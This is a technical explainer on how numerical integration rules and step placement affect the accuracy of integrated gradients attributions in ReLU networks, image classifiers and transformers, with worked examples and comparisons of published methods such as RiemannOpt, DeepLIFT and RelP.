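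Gauss-Legendre underestimates the rise because its points at 0.069 and 0.330 lie on either side of it. The slope reaches 5 at the centre but is only about 1.3 at both of these points, and the other two points are on the flat part. Simpson's rule overestimates the rise because it gives a weight of one third to the point at 0.25, which is near the centre. The error bound for four-point Gauss-Legendre is too loose to be useful here. It is about 2,200, because the eighth derivative of the slope reaches almost 4 trillion, while the actual error is 0.34.

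At 16 points, the rules rank close to how the theory predicts. Gauss-Legendre has an error of 0.0001, about a tenth of the midpoint rule's and about a hundredth of the right sum's. It has this advantage only once several points fall on the rise, so the width of the sharpest change along the path matters more than the function's smoothness.

Random sampling does badly on this example. The slope has a standard deviation of about 1.54 along the line, so the typical error is 0.77 with four samples and 0.38 with 16. Reducing the error to 5% of the change takes about 980 samples. Random sampling makes more sense when the method also averages over many baselines, as Expected Gradients does.

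### Jumps in the gradient of a ReLU network

In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps wherever the path crosses from one linear piece to the next. No rule with fixed points can know where in an interval a jump occurs. If a jump of size J lies a fraction r of the way through an interval, the errors are:

- −J(1 − r)/m for the left sum
- Jr/m for the right sum
- J(r − ½)/m for the trapezoidal rule

All three errors shrink in proportion to 1/m. The trapezoidal rule halves the largest possible error but loses its 1/m² convergence. Simpson's rule and Gauss-Legendre also assume that the gradient is close to a polynomial between points, which is false at a jump.

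The loan example from the previous section has one jump, a third of the way along the line. The exact attribution to income is 13.33.

| Rule | m = 4 | m = 8 | m = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left sum | 10.00 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| Right sum | 15.00 | 15.00 | 13.75 |
| Midpoint | 15.00 | 12.50 | 13.75 |
| Trapezoidal (one extra gradient) | 12.50 | 13.75 | 13.13 |
| Simpson (one extra gradient) | 11.67 | 14.17 | 12.92 |
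| Gauss-Legendre | 10.00 | 13.63 | 13.72 |

Gauss-Legendre is slightly less accurate with 16 points than with 8. With four points, its error is as large as the left sum's, because its second point, at 0.330, is just before the jump at 0.333.

Two examples in Captum's documentation show the same effect. In the first, a small ReLU network switches on exactly halfway between the baseline and the input. The 50 Gauss-Legendre points are symmetric about the middle, so exactly half of the weight falls on the active part, and the completeness gap is about 0.00001. The second example uses 100 points on a similar network, and the attributions imply that this network switches on a third of the way along. The computed attributions are 3.343 and −1.337, while the exact values are 3.333 and −1.333. The gap is 0.0057, almost 500 times as large as in the first example, despite twice as many points. A trapezoidal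 sum with 100 intervals would be about as accurate, giving 3.325 and −1.330.

### Measurements against the exact integral

Sotoudeh and Thakur also ran their 5% experiment on the CIFAR-10 networks with two other rules. The average numbers of steps were:

| Network | Left sum | Right sum | Trapezoidal | Saving over the left sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| convsmall | 137 | 139 | 92 | 33% |
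| convmedium | 150 | 148 | 92 | 39% |
| convbig | 269 | 278 | 223 | 17% |

The averages leave out runs over 1,000 steps, which could make a rule that fails often look better than it is. On all three networks, the trapezoidal rule was also less accurate than the left and right sums for some images. Sotoudeh and Thakur still recommend it over the left sum, which is sensible because it needs at most one extra gradient.

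The saving is about what one would expect from jumps in the gradient. The trapezoidal rule removes the part of the left sum's error that comes from the difference between the gradients at the two ends of the line. The remaining error depends on where the jumps fall between the points, and only more points can reduce it. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not test the midpoint rule or Gauss-Legendre, so their table can't show which rule needs the fewest gradients.

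*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2024) compares integration rules on Gaussian processes, which are smooth statistical models that make predictions from the similarity between a new input and the training data. The paper derives IG in closed form for common versions of these models, so the approximations can be compared with exact attributions. For a model that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements, the trapezoidal rule was much more accurate than the right sum.

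Butler and colleagues report a similar improvement for Simpson's rule, but their formula weights the start, middle and end of each interval 1, 2, 1 instead of the correct 1, 4, 1. With those weights, the formula is the trapezoidal rule with intervals half as wide. Unless their code differs from the formula, the experiment compares two spacings of the trapezoidal rule and doesn't test a higher-order rule. They also point out that inputs farther from the baseline need more intervals for the same resolution. A step count that works for one baseline may therefore be too low for another.

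### What the libraries use

Captum uses Gauss-Legendre with 50 steps by default. It also supports the left, right, midpoint and trapezoidal rules, but not Simpson's. Alibi, a library that implements IG for TensorFlow and Keras models, supports the same five rules, and the usage example in its documentation also uses Gauss-Legendre with 50 steps.

Captum uses Gauss-Legendre by default because, according to its documentation, it "approximates the fastest", though no measurement is given. This is true for smooth gradients and enough points. For ReLU networks, the arithmetic above gives no reason to expect an advantage over the trapezoidal rule. Gauss-Legendre probably suits transformers better than ReLU networks, since attention, layer normalisation and many of their activation functions are smooth. But a smooth function can still change sharply over a short stretch of the path, as the sigmoid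 does, and there appears to be no published comparison showing how often this happens in transformers.

A good default rule does not guarantee that 50 steps will be enough. The language models in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* needed 500 to 1,000 steps before the completeness gap settled.

Gauss-Legendre also needs more new gradients than the trapezoidal rule when one checks a result by doubling the number of steps. The trapezoidal rule with 100 intervals reuses all 51 gradients from the run with 50, so it needs only 50 new ones. Gauss-Legendre needs 100 new ones because its points for 100 steps are all different from those for 50.

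### Adaptive rules

Gauss-Kronrod rules avoid this waste. They keep the n points of a Gauss-Legendre rule and add n + 1 new ones, placed to make the larger set as accurate as possible. The 2n + 1 gradients give two estimates of the integral, one from all the points and one from the n original points alone. If the estimates differ by more than a chosen tolerance, an adaptive integrator halves the interval and repeats the procedure on each half, until the two estimates agree within the tolerance on every subinterval.

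For the sigmoid, a 7-point Gauss-Kronrod rule gives 0.918 and the 3-point rule inside it gives 0.725. The difference of 0.193 is above the tolerance of 0.1 for each interval, so the procedure splits the path in half. The two estimates are then 0.974 and 1.035 for the first half, and both are about 0.002 for the second. These differences are within the tolerance, so the procedure stops with a total of 0.977 after 21 gradients. The midpoint rule was more accurate with only 16, but this procedure also gives an error estimate and would have continued if the rise had been steeper.

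An attribution needs one integral per feature, but the textbook procedure handles only one integral. Applying it to the sum over features would be a mistake, because errors can cancel in the sum, as they do in the cubic example.

Hegazy, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Path Optimization for Finding Transition States*, show how to do it for a whole vector. Their problem comes from chemistry: they look for the path by which atoms rearrange during a reaction, and at each round of the search they integrate a gradient vector along the current path. The integrator works as follows:

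1. It divides the path into 11 segments and computes the gradient vector at 9 points in each. Seven of these form a Gauss-Kronrod rule with a 3-point rule inside it, and the other two are the ends of the segment, which have zero weight.
2. For each segment it subtracts one estimate from the other, which gives a vector of errors, and takes the length of this vector.
3. It compares this length with a tolerance, which can be a fixed number or a fraction of the length of the whole integral.
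4. It cuts all the segments that fail in half and evaluates the new points in parallel. A segment that has already gone through five cuts is accepted even if it still fails.

Integrating all features together as a vector requires no extra gradients, but the features have to share the same points, so a sharp change in one forces more steps for all of them. The length of the error vector mostly reflects the largest errors. If the tolerance is 1% of the length of the attribution vector, a feature whose attribution is smaller than the tolerance can have the wrong sign when the procedure stops. Estimating small attributions accurately would require a separate tolerance for each feature, and probably many more steps.

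Adaptive rules could in principle handle a jump well, because each round halves the interval that contains it for a constant number of new gradients. This helps if a few large jumps dominate. In the smallest of Sotoudeh and Thakur's networks, however, a path has about 2,600 linear pieces on average, so isolating every jump would mean refining almost everywhere. Adaptive rules can also stop too early. If all the points miss the stretch where a feature's gradient is nonzero, as probably happened on some of Liu and colleagues' digit images, both estimates are zero, so the rule stops. A dense first round reduces this risk, but the 99 evaluations in Hegazy and colleagues' first round are already about twice Captum's default.

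Adaptive integrators can also take longer to run, because they have to finish one round before choosing the points for the next. In a physics calculation, *Towards quantitative precision in functional QCD I* (2024) found that rules with a fixed number of points were at least ten times faster than adaptive routines, mainly because fixed rules are easy to run in parallel and skip the error checks. The paper estimates the error by slightly raising the number of points and comparing the results. Evaluating each of an adaptive integrator's rounds in parallel, as Hegazy and colleagues do, should narrow the gap.

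Nobody appears to have published a test of Gauss-Kronrod rules, or of any rule that stops when two estimates agree, for feature attribution. Methods such as *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) differ because they place a fixed number of steps unevenly. The closest case is Achara and colleagues' work on language models, in which the number of steps varied with the baseline. For one calculation, they used 512 points for 123 of their 128 baseline questions and 2,048 for the other five. That makes 73,216 gradients, or 27.9% of the 262,144 needed to use 2,048 points for every baseline. They never ran that larger calculation, so nobody knows how its accuracy compares. The 73,216 also excludes the earlier runs and diagnostic checks.

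## Does it help to place more steps where the output changes most?

Integrated gradients with equally spaced steps computes most of its gradients where the output hardly changes. In an example from Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, the image classifier InceptionV3's class probability for one photograph reached 0.83 a quarter of the way from the baseline to the input, and 0.89 at the input. Equal spacing puts three quarters of the steps on the remaining stretch, where the probability rises by only 0.06.

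This photograph is fairly typical. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tracked the logit, the score a classifier computes for a class before converting scores to probabilities. On ImageNet photographs, the logit had made 90% of its rise after an average of 28% of the path for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19.

### Sharing out steps by the change in output

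Bhat and Raychowdhury use a few forward passes to find out where the output changes, and then divide up the steps accordingly:

1. Cut the path into n equal intervals and run a forward pass at each of the n + 1 boundaries.
2. Take the absolute change in the class probability over each interval.
3. Share out the m steps among the intervals in proportion to the square roots of these changes.
4. Run ordinary IG with equal steps inside each interval and add up the results.

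They first tried making the number of steps proportional to the change itself, but this left almost no steps for the flat intervals. Suppose the probability in the example above starts near 0, and the last three of four intervals each add 0.02 to it. Out of 100 steps, the proportional rule gives about 93 to the first interval and 2 to each of the others. The square-root rule gives 68 to the first and about 11 to each of the others.

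The scan takes little time because it needs no backward passes. With eight intervals it takes nine forward passes, while IG on this network often takes hundreds of forward and backward passes. The scan also sets the positions of all the steps before any gradients are computed, so the software can still process the steps in batches.

On InceptionV3 and ImageNet, the method cut the number of steps needed for a completeness gap of 0.02 by a factor of 2.7, and the running time by a factor of 2.6. For a stricter gap of 0.005, both factors were 3.6. These times include the scan, which took between 0.2% and 3.2% of the total. Adding intervals reduced the gap up to eight intervals, but beyond that the gap grew again because some intervals received almost no steps.

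The sigmoid from the previous section shows where the gain comes from, because its output rises almost entirely in the first third of the path. With two intervals, the output changes by 0.980 in the first half and 0.002 in the second, so the square-root rule assigns 3.8 of four steps to the first half and 0.2 to the second. Bhat and Raychowdhury don't state a minimum per interval, but if each interval gets at least one step, the split is three and one. Midpoint steps then give 0.967 instead of the exact 0.982, an error of 1.6%, compared with 9.5% for four equal midpoint steps. This method needs three extra forward passes.

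Some of the reported saving may depend on which integration rule the method was compared with. Bhat and Raychowdhury's printed formula for ordinary IG evaluates the gradient at m + 1 points, including both endpoints, and gives each a weight of 1/m, so the weights add up to slightly more than 1. They did not compare their method with Gauss-Legendre integration, Captum's default.

### One set of points for a whole model

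A large change in output doesn't by itself call for many steps, because integration error comes from changes in the gradient.

In the loan example from the earlier sections, the only difficulty is the kink a third of the way along the path. With two intervals, the score changes by 0.5 in the first half and 1.5 in the second. The square-root rule therefore gives one of four steps to the half with the kink and three to the half where the gradient is constant. The attribution to income comes out as 10.00, while four equal midpoint steps give 15.00 and the exact value is 13.33. The uneven steps have doubled the error. (With eight steps the rule happens to be exact, because a boundary between two steps coincides with the kink.)

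Swain and Singhi, whose paper appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, base their method, RiemannOpt, on g′, the rate at which a feature's gradient changes along the path. Their estimate of the left sum's error, about ½|g′|h² for an interval of width h, also holds when the intervals differ in width. Adding it up over the intervals between neighbouring points αₖ and αₖ₊₁ gives the bound:

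$$|\text{error}| \lesssim \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |g'(\alpha_k)|\, (\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)^2$$

Wide intervals add little error where |g′| is small, so more of the steps should go where it is large. For a fixed number of steps, the error bound is smallest when the density of steps is proportional to the square root of |g′|, so a stretch where the gradient changes four times as fast should have twice as many steps per unit of length. This gives some support to the square root in Bhat and Raychowdhury's rule, although they apply it to the change in output. For the sigmoid, the best placement roughly halves the left sum's bound, from about 4.8/m with equal steps to about 2.3/m, but uneven spacing can't make the error shrink faster than 1/m.

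The difficulty is that nobody knows g′ before computing gradients. RiemannOpt estimates it once per model and reuses the result:

1. Choose 200 correctly classified images at random and compute gradients at 128 equally spaced points on each path.
2. For every pixel, divide the difference between neighbouring gradients by the distance between the points, and take the absolute value.
3. Average over pixels and images, which gives a single curve for |g′| along the path.
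4. Search for the m points that minimise the bound, using a standard optimisation procedure (Powell's method).

Step 2 takes absolute values before averaging, so opposite changes in two pixels can't cancel. This is an advantage over the output change that Bhat and Raychowdhury use.

The preparation takes 200 × 128 = 25,600 gradients. Swain and Singhi then applied the learned points to about 40,000 ImageNet photographs, again with InceptionV3. Besides IG they tested Guided IG, whose path depends on the gradients, and Blur IG, whose path runs from a blurred image to the sharp one. The average completeness gaps, as a percentage of the change in output, were:

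| Method | Points | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | equal | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| IG | RiemannOpt | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Blur IG | equal | 88.6% | 55.4% | 26.8% | 11.4% |
| Blur IG | RiemannOpt | 26.9% | 12.3% | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Guided IG | equal | 78.6% | 78.8% | 72.5% | 61.2% |
| Guided IG | RiemannOpt | 66.6% | 73.1% | 71.1% | 61.0% |

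For ordinary IG, 16 learned points do about as well as 32 equally spaced ones. That saves 16 gradients per image, which makes up for the computation used in preparation after about 1,600 images. But a 40% gap is still far too large for the usual 5% rule, and at 128 steps, where the gap is nearly acceptable, the advantage has almost disappeared. The error bound doesn't explain the shrinking advantage, since the bound would fall by the same percentage at any step count. The averaged curve may leave out finer changes in individual images, or the search may work poorly when it adjusts 128 positions at once.

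Blur IG gains much more. Its 16 learned points match 64 equally spaced ones, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a fourfold reduction in steps. Most of the sharpening happens late on this path, and the gradients change fastest about 80% of the way along. For IG, they change fastest at about 10%, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognise.

Guided IG gains little, probably because its path changes when the points move, as Swain and Singhi suggest. RiemannOpt's derivation assumes that the path stays the same wherever the points lie. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) explains that the distance covered per step is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so a run with 16 steps computes its gradients at different places from a run with 128 and follows a different path. Swain and Singhi also describe 16 learned points as matching 128 equally spaced ones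 for Guided IG, but the gaps are 66.6% and 61.2%, so neither result is usable as an approximation of the integral.

A single set of points works only if the gradients change in similar places on different images. Swain and Singhi plotted the curves for several photographs and found similar shapes. They think this is because InceptionV3's training included random changes in brightness, which taught it to recognise dark images. A model trained differently, or a different baseline, might need points in other places.

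### Errors on the flat part of the path

Both studies used one image classifier and measured accuracy by the completeness gap, which can be small even when the errors for individual features are large. Neither compared its attributions with exact ones. The gap is even less reliable than usual for Bhat and Raychowdhury's method, because it uses the output itself to place steps where they will most reduce the gap.

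Adding two features to the sigmoid shows what can go wrong:

$$F(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(20(x_1 - 0.2)\big) + 10x_2^3 - 10x_3^3$$

All features go from 0 to 1 together, so the two cubic terms cancel everywhere on the path and the output is the same as before. The scan again finds that nearly all the change is in the first half. With four midpoint steps, the attributions are:

| | Exact | Four equal steps | Three steps, then one |
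| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0.982 | 0.889 | 0.967 |
| x₂ | 10 | 9.844 | 9.653 |
| x₃ | −10 | −9.844 | −9.653 |
| Completeness gap | 0 | 0.093 | 0.015 |
| Summed absolute error | 0 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The uneven steps reduce the gap by a factor of six but raise the total error by about three quarters. The error rises because the gradients of x₂ and x₃ change fastest near the input, where the output is flat and there is now only one step.

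Real classifiers also have large gradients on the flat part of the path. Miglani and colleagues computed the integral with 200 steps for each of 2,500 photographs and split it where the logit had made 90% of its rise. By completeness, the part after the split contributes only 10% of the sum of the attributions. But its vector of pixel attributions was on average 2.5 times as long as the earlier part's for Inception-v3, and about 1.7 to 1.8 times as long for ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The sum is small because large positive and negative attributions cancel, as in the example.

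A method that uses fewer steps on the flat stretch therefore uses fewer steps for what may be the larger part of the attribution vector. How much this matters depends on how quickly the pixel gradients change there, which Miglani and colleagues did not report. They found that the two parts of the integral point in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 for Inception-v3 (1 means the same direction), so gradients from the early part are a poor substitute for later ones.

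The effect may be weaker in Bhat and Raychowdhury's experiment, which explained the probability instead of the logit. Converting logits to probabilities multiplies the gradient of the class's logit by p(1 − p), where p is the class probability. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.10 at p = 0.89, so it shrinks the gradients on the flat stretch. Comparing the results with a many-step reference on a few dozen images would have shown whether the remaining problem is large enough to matter.

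### Integrated decision gradients

*Integrated Decision Gradients* combines uneven steps with a change to the integral. The method first runs forward passes at 50 equally spaced points. To set the number of steps in each interval, it multiplies the interval's share of the total rise in the logit by the total number of steps (also 50) and rounds the result. In one example, 31 of the 50 steps fell in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2.

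This is the proportional rule that Bhat and Raychowdhury rejected. An interval with less than 1% of the rise gets no steps because its share rounds to zero, so the sum omits its gradients. The scan also takes more forward passes than theirs. Its 50 forward passes add noticeably to the runtime of 50 forward and backward passes, although the paper describes the sampling as free of a runtime penalty.

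The method then multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output at that point, so flat stretches count for little even if steps fall there. This weighting can break completeness even for functions that never decrease along the path, although the paper claims otherwise. For a sigmoid of one feature, which rises all the way, the weighted integral gives an attribution of 3.33 for a change in output of 0.982. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* shows that weighting the gradients by a function w(α) leaves a completeness gap equal to the absolute value of the integral of (1 − w(α)) times the output's slope. This gap is normally not zero. Integrated decision gradients therefore doesn't approximate IG, and more steps won't bring its attributions closer to IG's.

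An experiment in the paper's appendix separates the two changes on the classifier ResNet-101. It uses insertion and deletion tests, where higher is better for insertion and lower for deletion:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IG, equal steps | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| IG, uneven steps | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| Integrated decision gradients, equal steps | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| Integrated decision gradients, uneven steps | 0.586 | 0.110 |

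The paper concludes that uneven steps improve ordinary IG only slightly, and that most of the benefit comes from the weighting. Even that slight improvement may not come from a more accurate integral. Miglani and colleagues found that leaving out the flat stretch improved results on a similar test of the ranking, and a rule that assigns no steps to flat intervals leaves out part of that stretch. Uneven steps matter more for the weighted method because the weighting concentrates its integral on a shorter stretch. For the paper's example image, 50 uneven steps produced a map as good as one from 600 equal steps.

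### Language models

No published work appears to test uneven steps along the straight-line path on a language model. The methods could be applied to one, since a scan of nine forward passes is possible for any model. But a path from zero embeddings to a sentence has no obvious counterpart to the moment when a dark photograph becomes recognisable, so the results for InceptionV3 are weak evidence about where the steps should go in a language model. Researchers have designed paths for text whose points stay close to real words, but these replace the straight line.

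Work on language models has mostly varied the number of steps. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues measured the completeness gap at different step counts. They found that the best number differs between inputs and recommend choosing it separately for each one. If the shape of the path varies as much as the best step count does, one set of points per model will probably work less well for text than for photographs, and a fresh scan for each input would be safer.

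Achara and colleagues put extra steps on difficult paths instead of difficult stretches of a path. In the calculation with 128 baseline questions, they checked each path's completeness gap separately so that gaps of opposite sign could not cancel. They used more steps for only five paths. The average gap was then 0.004, within their limit of 0.01, and the largest was 0.025, within their limit of 0.05, on a model score between 0 and 1.

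Uneven placement might matter most when compute limits a study to a few steps. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) used seven steps on a language model and repeated the analysis with fewer. The main result, a difference in similarity between attributions, was 0.10 with three steps, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven. The 95% intervals for three and four steps did not overlap. Three steps may have missed a short stretch of the path where the gradients change sharply, but the study varied only the number of steps, so it can't show whether three better-placed ones would have been enough.

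## When can one backward pass replace the whole path?

If a feature's gradient is the same at every point on the path, one backward pass at any point gives the exact integral. One pass is also enough if the gradient changes along the path by a factor known in advance.

### Networks that scale with their input

Take a baseline of zero, so that the points on the path are αx, and suppose that for every positive α

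$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x)$$

Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree k. Doubling the input multiplies the output by 2ᵏ. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ and dividing by α gives the gradient at any point on the path:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha^{k-1}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The gradient on the right doesn't depend on α, and the average of αᵏ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/k, so

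$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{k}\; x_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

For example, x₁x₂x₃ has degree 3. At (2, 3, 4) the output is 24, and Gradient × Input gives each feature 24. Dividing by 3 gives the exact attributions, 8 each, which add up to the output. For functions of degree 1, Gradient × Input is already exact.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove this formula for k ≥ 1 and point out that many image classifiers are almost homogeneous of degree 1. Convolutions, ReLUs, max-pooling and average pooling all double their output when their input doubles. The exceptions are the bias terms, the constants a layer adds after multiplying by its weights. In a network without bias terms, the number entering each ReLU is proportional to α, so it never changes sign between the baseline and the input. The whole path is then a single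 linear piece, so one gradient gives the same result that ExactLine computes from thousands.

Hesse and colleagues trained three classifiers on ImageNet with and without bias terms. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses, and compared Gradient × Input with a many-step approximation of IG:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with bias | Top-5 accuracy without bias | Difference from IG with bias | Difference from IG without bias |
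| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

VGG16 loses little accuracy, but ResNet-50's share of failures rises from 7.4% to 8.9%, about a fifth more. The single gradient is exact here, so the remaining differences from IG come from the many-step approximation.

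They also blurred the least important pixels step by step and measured how well the network's score for the correct class held up. On the AlexNet without bias terms, the single gradient scored 7.38, the same as IG with 128 steps. Expected Gradients with one sample scored 5.41, and a random ranking scored 3.81. IG on the ordinary AlexNet scored slightly higher, at 7.57, but scores from different networks aren't strictly comparable.

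The saving matters most when attributions are part of training. A developer can penalize attributions in the training objective, for instance to stop a model from relying on a particular feature, but the software then has to compute attributions at every step. In an experiment on predicting ten-year survival from medical survey data, Expected Gradients needed about 32 samples to match the single gradient on a network without bias terms, and it did slightly better with more. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues found that training with 32 samples took about 130 times as long as training with the single gradient.

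The formula works only for networks trained without bias terms, because removing the biases after training would change the predictions. The explained output has to be a logit, because converting logits to probabilities destroys the scaling. The baseline has to be zero, so a feature with a value near zero gets a small attribution even if its low value mattered.

Homogeneity also limits what the network can compute. At 30% contrast, every logit is 30% of its original value, so the ranking of the classes stays the same. The accuracy of the AlexNet without bias terms did not fall on low-contrast images, while the ordinary AlexNet's fell sharply. But the logits can't level off as the image brightens, so no network of this kind can compute the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This restriction is how Hesse and colleagues avoid saturation along the path.

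### Why transformers don't qualify

Removing bias terms doesn't make a transformer homogeneous. Its parts respond to a doubled input in different ways:

| Part | Output when the input doubles |
| --- | --- |
| Linear layer without bias | doubles |
| Layer normalisation | stays almost the same |
| SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU | goes from 0.73 to 1.76 for inputs of 1 and 2 |
| Gate, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry | quadruples if both vectors double |
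| Softmax over attention scores | concentrates on the largest score |

A transformer adds the output of each block to a running sum, called the residual stream. Terms that scale differently end up in the same sum, so no single k describes how the sum scales.

Normalisation causes the most trouble. It divides a vector by its own size, so it is homogeneous of degree 0, apart from the effect of a small constant ε in the denominator. For a homogeneous function F of degree k, the sum of xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ over all features is k times the output, which is zero when k = 0. Gradient × Input through a normalisation layer therefore produces positive and negative scores that cancel, whatever the output is. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "relevance collapse".

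Many-step IG can be inaccurate here too. If a vector's entries have a typical size of 1 and ε is 0.00001, its normalised version completes 95% of its change in the first 1% of the path from zero. Fifty equally spaced steps that end at the input recover only about 3% of that change. The change is more gradual for shorter vectors, so the severity of the error depends on the size of a model's embeddings relative to ε.

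### Gradient × Input as a linear approximation

On a network that isn't homogeneous, Gradient × Input is the right sum with one step. It also follows from a first-order Taylor expansion. Write dᵢ for xᵢ − xᵢ′, the change in feature i from the baseline. Treating F as linear around the input gives

$$F(x) - F(x') \approx \sum_i d_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

and each term of the sum is one feature's attribution. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, describe the method in these terms for the internal parts of language models. There, dᵢ is the difference between a component's activations on two prompts.

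The error follows from the second derivatives. At a point a fraction α of the way along the path, the remaining distance to the input is (1 − α)d. If Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which feature i's gradient changes with feature j, the gradient at that point is lower than at the input by about (1 − α) Σⱼ Hᵢⱼdⱼ. The average of 1 − α is one half, so

$$d_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx \frac{1}{2}\, d_i \sum_j H_{ij}\, d_j$$

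A feature's error thus depends on its own curvature and on its interactions with all the other features. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, Gradient × Input gives each feature 6 and IG gives 3, so the error is 3, exactly as estimated. For the cubic example from the earlier sections, the estimated error for x₁ is 3 but the true error is 2, because the third derivative also matters. Halving the distance to the baseline cuts the error to about a quarter but only roughly halves the attributions, so the approximation works best when the input and baseline are close together.

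The error term does not detect saturation in a ReLU network, because the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has zero first and second derivatives at x = 2, so the predicted error is 0. The true error is 1, which is the whole attribution.

Attributing part of the output to the bias terms can restore completeness. A ReLU network is homogeneous of degree 1 in its inputs and bias terms taken together, so their shares add up to the output. FullGrad does this, and *LibraGrad* (2024) describes it as Gradient × Input plus the corresponding scores for the bias terms. Including the bias terms doesn't help with the saturated example, where the bias term outside the ReLU gets the full output of 1 and x still gets nothing.

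The shares can also mislead when no ReLU is saturated. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, the output is 1, but Gradient × Input gives 11 to x and −10 to the bias term. IG gives x an attribution of 1, because the unit is active only on the last eleventh of the path.

### DeepLIFT's ratio of differences

DeepLIFT, a method from the same year as IG, deals with both examples in one backward pass. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduces it with several rules, of which the Rescale rule is closest to IG:

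1. Run the network on the baseline and on the input, and store the number z that enters each nonlinear unit in both runs.
2. Replace the derivative of each unit f by the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input.
3. Run the backward pass as usual with these ratios, and multiply the result by the change in each input feature.

The ratio in step 2 is

$$\frac{f(z) - f(z')}{z - z'}$$

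where z′ is the value on the baseline. As *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows, this is ordinary backpropagation with a different slope at the nonlinear units. One run on the baseline can serve many inputs, so each further input takes one forward and one backward pass.

The ratio is also the exact average of the unit's slope as z moves in a straight line from z′ to its final value. DeepLIFT therefore applies IG to each unit separately. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) accordingly calls the Rescale rule a layer-wise version of IG and expects similar results from networks with few layers. In deeper networks the results can differ, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. A network with two ReLUs, one feeding into the other, is enough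 to show this:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\big)$$

Along the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1 and stays there for the last third. The inner ReLU becomes active halfway along, so x₁ affects the output only between one half and two thirds of the way. Its exact attribution is therefore 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. The gradient for x₂ is 1 on the first two thirds, so its attribution is 2/3.

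Each ReLU's input changes by 2 and its output by 1, so DeepLIFT uses a ratio of 1/2 for both. It gives x₁ an attribution of 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2 and x₂ an attribution of 1 × 1/2 = 1/2.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact IG | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepLIFT avoids saturation. It also satisfies completeness, so its completeness gap is always zero and can't be used to detect a difference from IG. The two averages ignore that x₁ starts to matter only halfway along the path, after x₂ alone has brought the output halfway to its ceiling. In this example, the Shapley values are also 1/2 each. The DeepLIFT paper suggests that its method can serve as a fast approximation of Shapley values, so a difference from IG need not mean that the attribution is worse.

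### RelP's rules for transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes three quarters of its score back to the first and one quarter to the second. In ReLU networks, the basic form of LRP gives the same result as Gradient × Input, as Hesse and colleagues note, so it doesn't solve the saturation problem there. In transformers, LRP differs from Gradient × Input because researchers have designed special rules for the parts whose output doesn't scale with their input.

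RelP, short for relevance patching, uses these rules to estimate the effects of activation patching, which replaces one internal activation by its value on another input and measures the change in output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that its estimates were usually closer to the true effects than those from plain gradients. Most of the rules hold something constant during the backward pass:

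| Part | Computation | What the backward pass does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalisation | divides a vector by its size | treats the divisor as a constant |
| SiLU or GELU | multiplies z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z | treats the factor as a constant |
| Attention | adds up values, weighted by attention | treats the attention weights as constants |
| Gate | multiplies two vectors | halves the gradient to both |
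| Linear layer | multiplies by weights | leaves the gradient alone, or damps noise or negative contributions |

The forward pass is unchanged, so the model's output stays the same. In a library such as PyTorch, one instruction holds a quantity constant by excluding it from the gradient computation.

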